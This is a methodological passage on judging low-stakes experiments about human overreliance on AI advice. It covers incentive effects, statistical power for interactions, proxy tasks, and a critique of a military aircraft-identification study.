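As in medicine, token-paid studies are a cheap way to compare displays before testing them on the job. But they give little idea of how many rare mistakes an overseer will catch late in a shift. Measuring this directly is expensive. A rater who checks 14 sentences an hour, with a mistake in one of every 100, would see about one mistake in seven hours, so showing each rater ten mistakes would mean paying for about 70 hours of work per person.

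## Judging what a low-stakes study can establish

A study in which nothing depended on the answers can be good evidence for one claim and almost useless for another. Researchers rarely discuss how their incentives may have affected the results, as Kaur and colleagues found, so readers usually have to judge this for themselves. They can do so in six steps:

1. Name the claim. It may be that an effect exists, that it goes in a certain direction, that it has a certain size, or that people in a real setting rely on AI at a certain rate. A rate in a real setting is the hardest of these to establish.
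2. Work out what careful work earned. Compare the pay of someone who checked every case with that of someone who copied the advice, and set the difference against the time that checking took.
3. Check whether effort could have improved the answer. Look for signs that people who took longer, or who had practised, did better.
4. Look for evidence that participants tried, such as accuracy above chance before they saw any advice.
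5. Ask whether higher stakes would change the level of reliance, the difference between conditions, or both.
6. Compare the participants, the AI's accuracy and the kinds of mistake with those in the setting you care about.

Low stakes weaken some results more than others. Suppose a study finds that an explanation doesn't help people catch an AI's mistakes. If participants earned nothing by reading the explanation, they may have skipped it, so the result is weak evidence about people who would read it. If the explanation did help unpaid participants, people with more to lose would presumably read it too, though they might have caught the mistakes without it.

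### Level and difference

The next table gives invented figures for how often two groups follow an AI's wrong advice. One group sees only the advice, and the other also sees an explanation.

| | Advice only | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token stakes | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Consequential stakes | 40% | 25% | −15 points |

Higher stakes reduce overreliance by 20 points in both groups, perhaps because everyone looks at the cases more carefully. The token-stakes version alone would therefore overestimate overreliance at higher stakes but correctly estimate the difference between the groups.

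The same token-stakes result could also come with this pattern:

| | Advice only | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token stakes | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Consequential stakes | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

Here the explanation helps when stakes are low and does harm when they are high. This could happen if higher stakes lead people with only the advice to solve the cases themselves, while people with an explanation spend their extra effort reading it and find it persuasive. Readers can't distinguish the two patterns from the token-stakes row, so they have to consider how participants would use extra effort and whether the explanation would help or hinder them.

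A difference in overreliance between two groups can also shrink because overreliance falls in both. If higher stakes cut it to 10 per cent among people who see only the advice, an explanation cannot reduce it by 15 points. The explanation might still prevent the same share of the remaining mistakes, so it helps to compare ratios as well as percentage points.

### How many people a comparison needs

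Suppose a researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50 to 40 per cent, and each participant sees one case with wrong advice. The number of people needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The whole experiment therefore needs 770 people.

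To find out whether stakes change the effect of an explanation, a researcher has to measure that effect under both real and hypothetical stakes. The difference between the two effects is called an interaction. Each effect estimate uses half of the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction of 10 points therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of 10 points.

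Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, points out that interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. If an interaction is half as large as the main effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many people. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the main effect then has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction are on average more than three times too large.

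More cases per person help only up to a point, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The right-hand column below assumes a correlation of 0.2 between answers by the same person.

| What the researcher wants to detect | Total, one case with wrong advice each | Total, ten such cases each |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 10 points | 770 | About 220 |
| An interaction of 10 points | About 3,080 | About 860 |
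| An interaction of 5 points | About 12,300 | About 3,450 |

A complete reversal is easier to detect. Finding the one in the invented table, an interaction of 25 points, would take about 470 people with one case each. Studies of a few hundred people can therefore find large reversals but will miss most moderate changes.

Now suppose a study with 50 people in each group, again with one case each, finds overreliance of 50 per cent at low stakes and 46 per cent at high stakes. The 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from −16 to +24 points, so higher stakes could have reduced overreliance a lot or increased it considerably. If the true fall were 10 points, a study of this size would have only about a 17 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result. The observed fall would have to be roughly 19 points or more to reach significance, so any significant fall would be at least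 nearly twice the true size. With 385 people per group, the interval would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate, and a result close to zero would be good evidence against a 10-point effect.

Researchers can't infer that pay changes an effect just because the effect is significant at one pay level and not at another. If an explanation reduces overreliance by 12 points at low pay (p = 0.02) and by 8 points at high pay (p = 0.12), the two effects differ by only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

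### Substitute tasks and simple tasks

An experiment can differ from real decisions in its task as well as its stakes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, criticised researchers for testing explanations with proxy tasks, in which participants predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. A proxy task forces people to study the explanation, which they might otherwise ignore.

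They tested this with photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time and explained its answers either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Of 183 Mechanical Turk workers who predicted the AI's answer, 62 per cent preferred the similar meals, but of 65 who judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, 63 per cent preferred the list of ingredients.

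People did not prefer the explanation that helped them most. When the AI was wrong, workers who made their own decisions were right 63 per cent of the time with similar meals but only 48 per cent with the list. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

This is good evidence that a change of task can reverse people's preferences, although the two groups of workers also received different pay ($2 and $5). It is not evidence about stakes, because both payments were flat. In a further study, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, higher stakes might have a similar effect, but these participants were not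 offered a bonus, so the study could not test this.

Realistic tasks are expensive, as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge, and they make it hard to change one thing at a time. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, which look nothing like medicine or law but let them vary the difficulty, the explanation and the pay separately. They argue that earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because the tasks covered a narrow range of effort. For example, checking an AI's list of ingredients and their calories takes about as much effort as guessing the calories in a meal, so the list saves people little work. Testing this idea properly requires a task in which researchers can adjust the effort involved.

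The two arguments are compatible. A maze experiment can show that people check advice more when checking is easier, and that may also hold for radiologists. But a hospital cannot use it to predict which of two displays its radiologists will use better, because that depends on how long they take to check each one.

### Was there anything to gain?

Before blaming low stakes for poor results, readers should ask how much better participants could have done. Guo and colleagues use a rational decision-maker's score as their benchmark and the score from always using the better source, the AI or the person, as their baseline. The gap between these scores is the most that combining the sources can add, and the researchers express participants' losses as a share of it.

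Suppose the baseline is 70 per cent accuracy and the benchmark is 80. A rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as participants did scores 78, and participants score 72. The two losses are:

- reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely: (80 − 78) / (80 − 70) = 0.2
- discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases: (78 − 72) / (80 − 70) = 0.6

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained hardly anything by also using the participants' judgement. Such an experiment can show whether people underrely on a better system, but it is a poor test of whether they can improve on its answers. The method also takes people's own answers as given, though higher stakes might improve those answers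 and so raise the benchmark. Researchers should therefore calculate the benchmark separately for each level of stakes.

The method can also detect differences that don't show up in accuracy. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, participants were about equally accurate whether or not they answered before seeing the AI's prediction, but Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

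### When the AI in the study is weak

Many present systems are far more accurate than the AI in a typical reliance experiment, and this changes what counts as good judgement.

Suppose a person is right in 80 of 100 cases with two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, the two disagree in 35 cases and the person is right in 20 of them, so always keeping their own answer is more accurate than copying the AI. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, they disagree in about 21 cases and the AI is right in nearly 20 of them, so always keeping their own answer is 18 points less accurate than copying. A display that makes people keep their own answers more often would therefore look helpful in an experiment with the weaker AI but could do harm with the stronger one.

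The AI's mistakes in an experiment can also differ from those of present systems. In the meal experiment, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which anyone can see is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that present systems often make plausible mistakes. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people followed more wrong advice from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. Experiments with a weak AI may therefore underestimate how often people miss the rare mistakes of a good system. These experiments can still show whether people respond to how much time and effort checking takes, since that doesn't depend on one level of accuracy.

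### An example: identifying enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could switch their answer. The study has become part of the evidence on military AI. Kahn and colleagues used its data to compare civilians with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

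Horowitz and Kahn's main claim is about the direction in which switching changes with AI background. People with a little knowledge and experience of AI switched most often after seeing its advice. The predicted rate rose from 20 per cent among people with the least AI background to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. But Horowitz and Kahn also saw no reason to expect the public to differ from the military personnel who identify aircraft. If they are right, the rates should apply to the military as well as the direction.

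Horowitz and Kahn report no payment for accuracy, so participants apparently earned nothing for careful work. In the easier rounds, they could improve their answers by comparing the aircraft with a guide. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice.

Most participants showed little sign of having mastered the task. In five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 right, when guessing would give 2.5. The cadets got 77 per cent of the same practice rounds right, so the task was possible, but civilians of similar age who had also attended university got only 52 per cent. Many civilians must have misunderstood the instructions, found the shapes hard to compare or not tried very hard. A bonus would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

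The advice is a bigger problem than the pay. It was right or wrong at random, even when participants read that the AI had undergone extensive testing. If participants did as well as they had in practice, switching after a disagreement lowered their chance of being right only from 53 to 47 per cent. Since they could not know that the advice was worthless, it was sensible to switch to the answer of an AI described as well tested. The switching rate therefore measures deference but not overreliance. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), a robot adviser also disagreed at random, this time about whether people were enemy combatants or civilians, so the same caution applies.

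Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring overreliance by looking only at easier rounds with AI advice. They report that civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 per cent, but these shares include rounds in which the advice was right. When they counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 18 and 8 per cent.

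They also report that civilians rejected correct advice in 45 per cent of rounds and cadets in 44 per cent, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These figures are hard to believe because only about half of the advice was correct, so 45 per cent of all rounds is about 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. Participants could have rejected that much correct advice only if their first answers in those rounds had nearly always been wrong. The count probably includes rounds in which participants agreed with the AI from the start.

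The cadets also show that both the rate of switching and the effect of describing the adviser's testing can vary between groups. Civilians switched in 11.7 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 11.4 per cent when it was described as still being tested. For cadets, the figures were 8.5 and 4.6 per cent. (A table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, perhaps because it counts switches differently.) The civilian results alone would suggest that the description hardly matters. Stakes in the experiment cannot explain the contrast, because cadets received a little course credit for finishing, whatever they answered. But the cadets had military training, did better at the task and took part three years later, so the cause is unclear.

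A real crew would differ from both groups. It would work with a system that is right far more often than half the time, and shooting down a friendly aircraft would have different consequences from missing an enemy one. How far it relied on the system would also depend on its orders. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the US Army's approach to its Patriot missile system favoured relying on the machine, while the Navy's approach to its AEGIS system favoured the crew's judgement.

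The aircraft study is therefore reasonable evidence that people who are unsure of an answer sometimes defer to an AI, and weaker evidence that a little knowledge of AI makes them defer more often. A military could not use it to estimate how often trained crews would follow wrong advice. A better version would show only aircraft that people can identify, make the AI right nine times in ten, and pay a randomly chosen half of participants for accuracy. If payment reduced overreliance from 18 to 8 per cent, the same gap as between civilians and cadets, a study that gave about 350 people one piece of wrong advice each would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.
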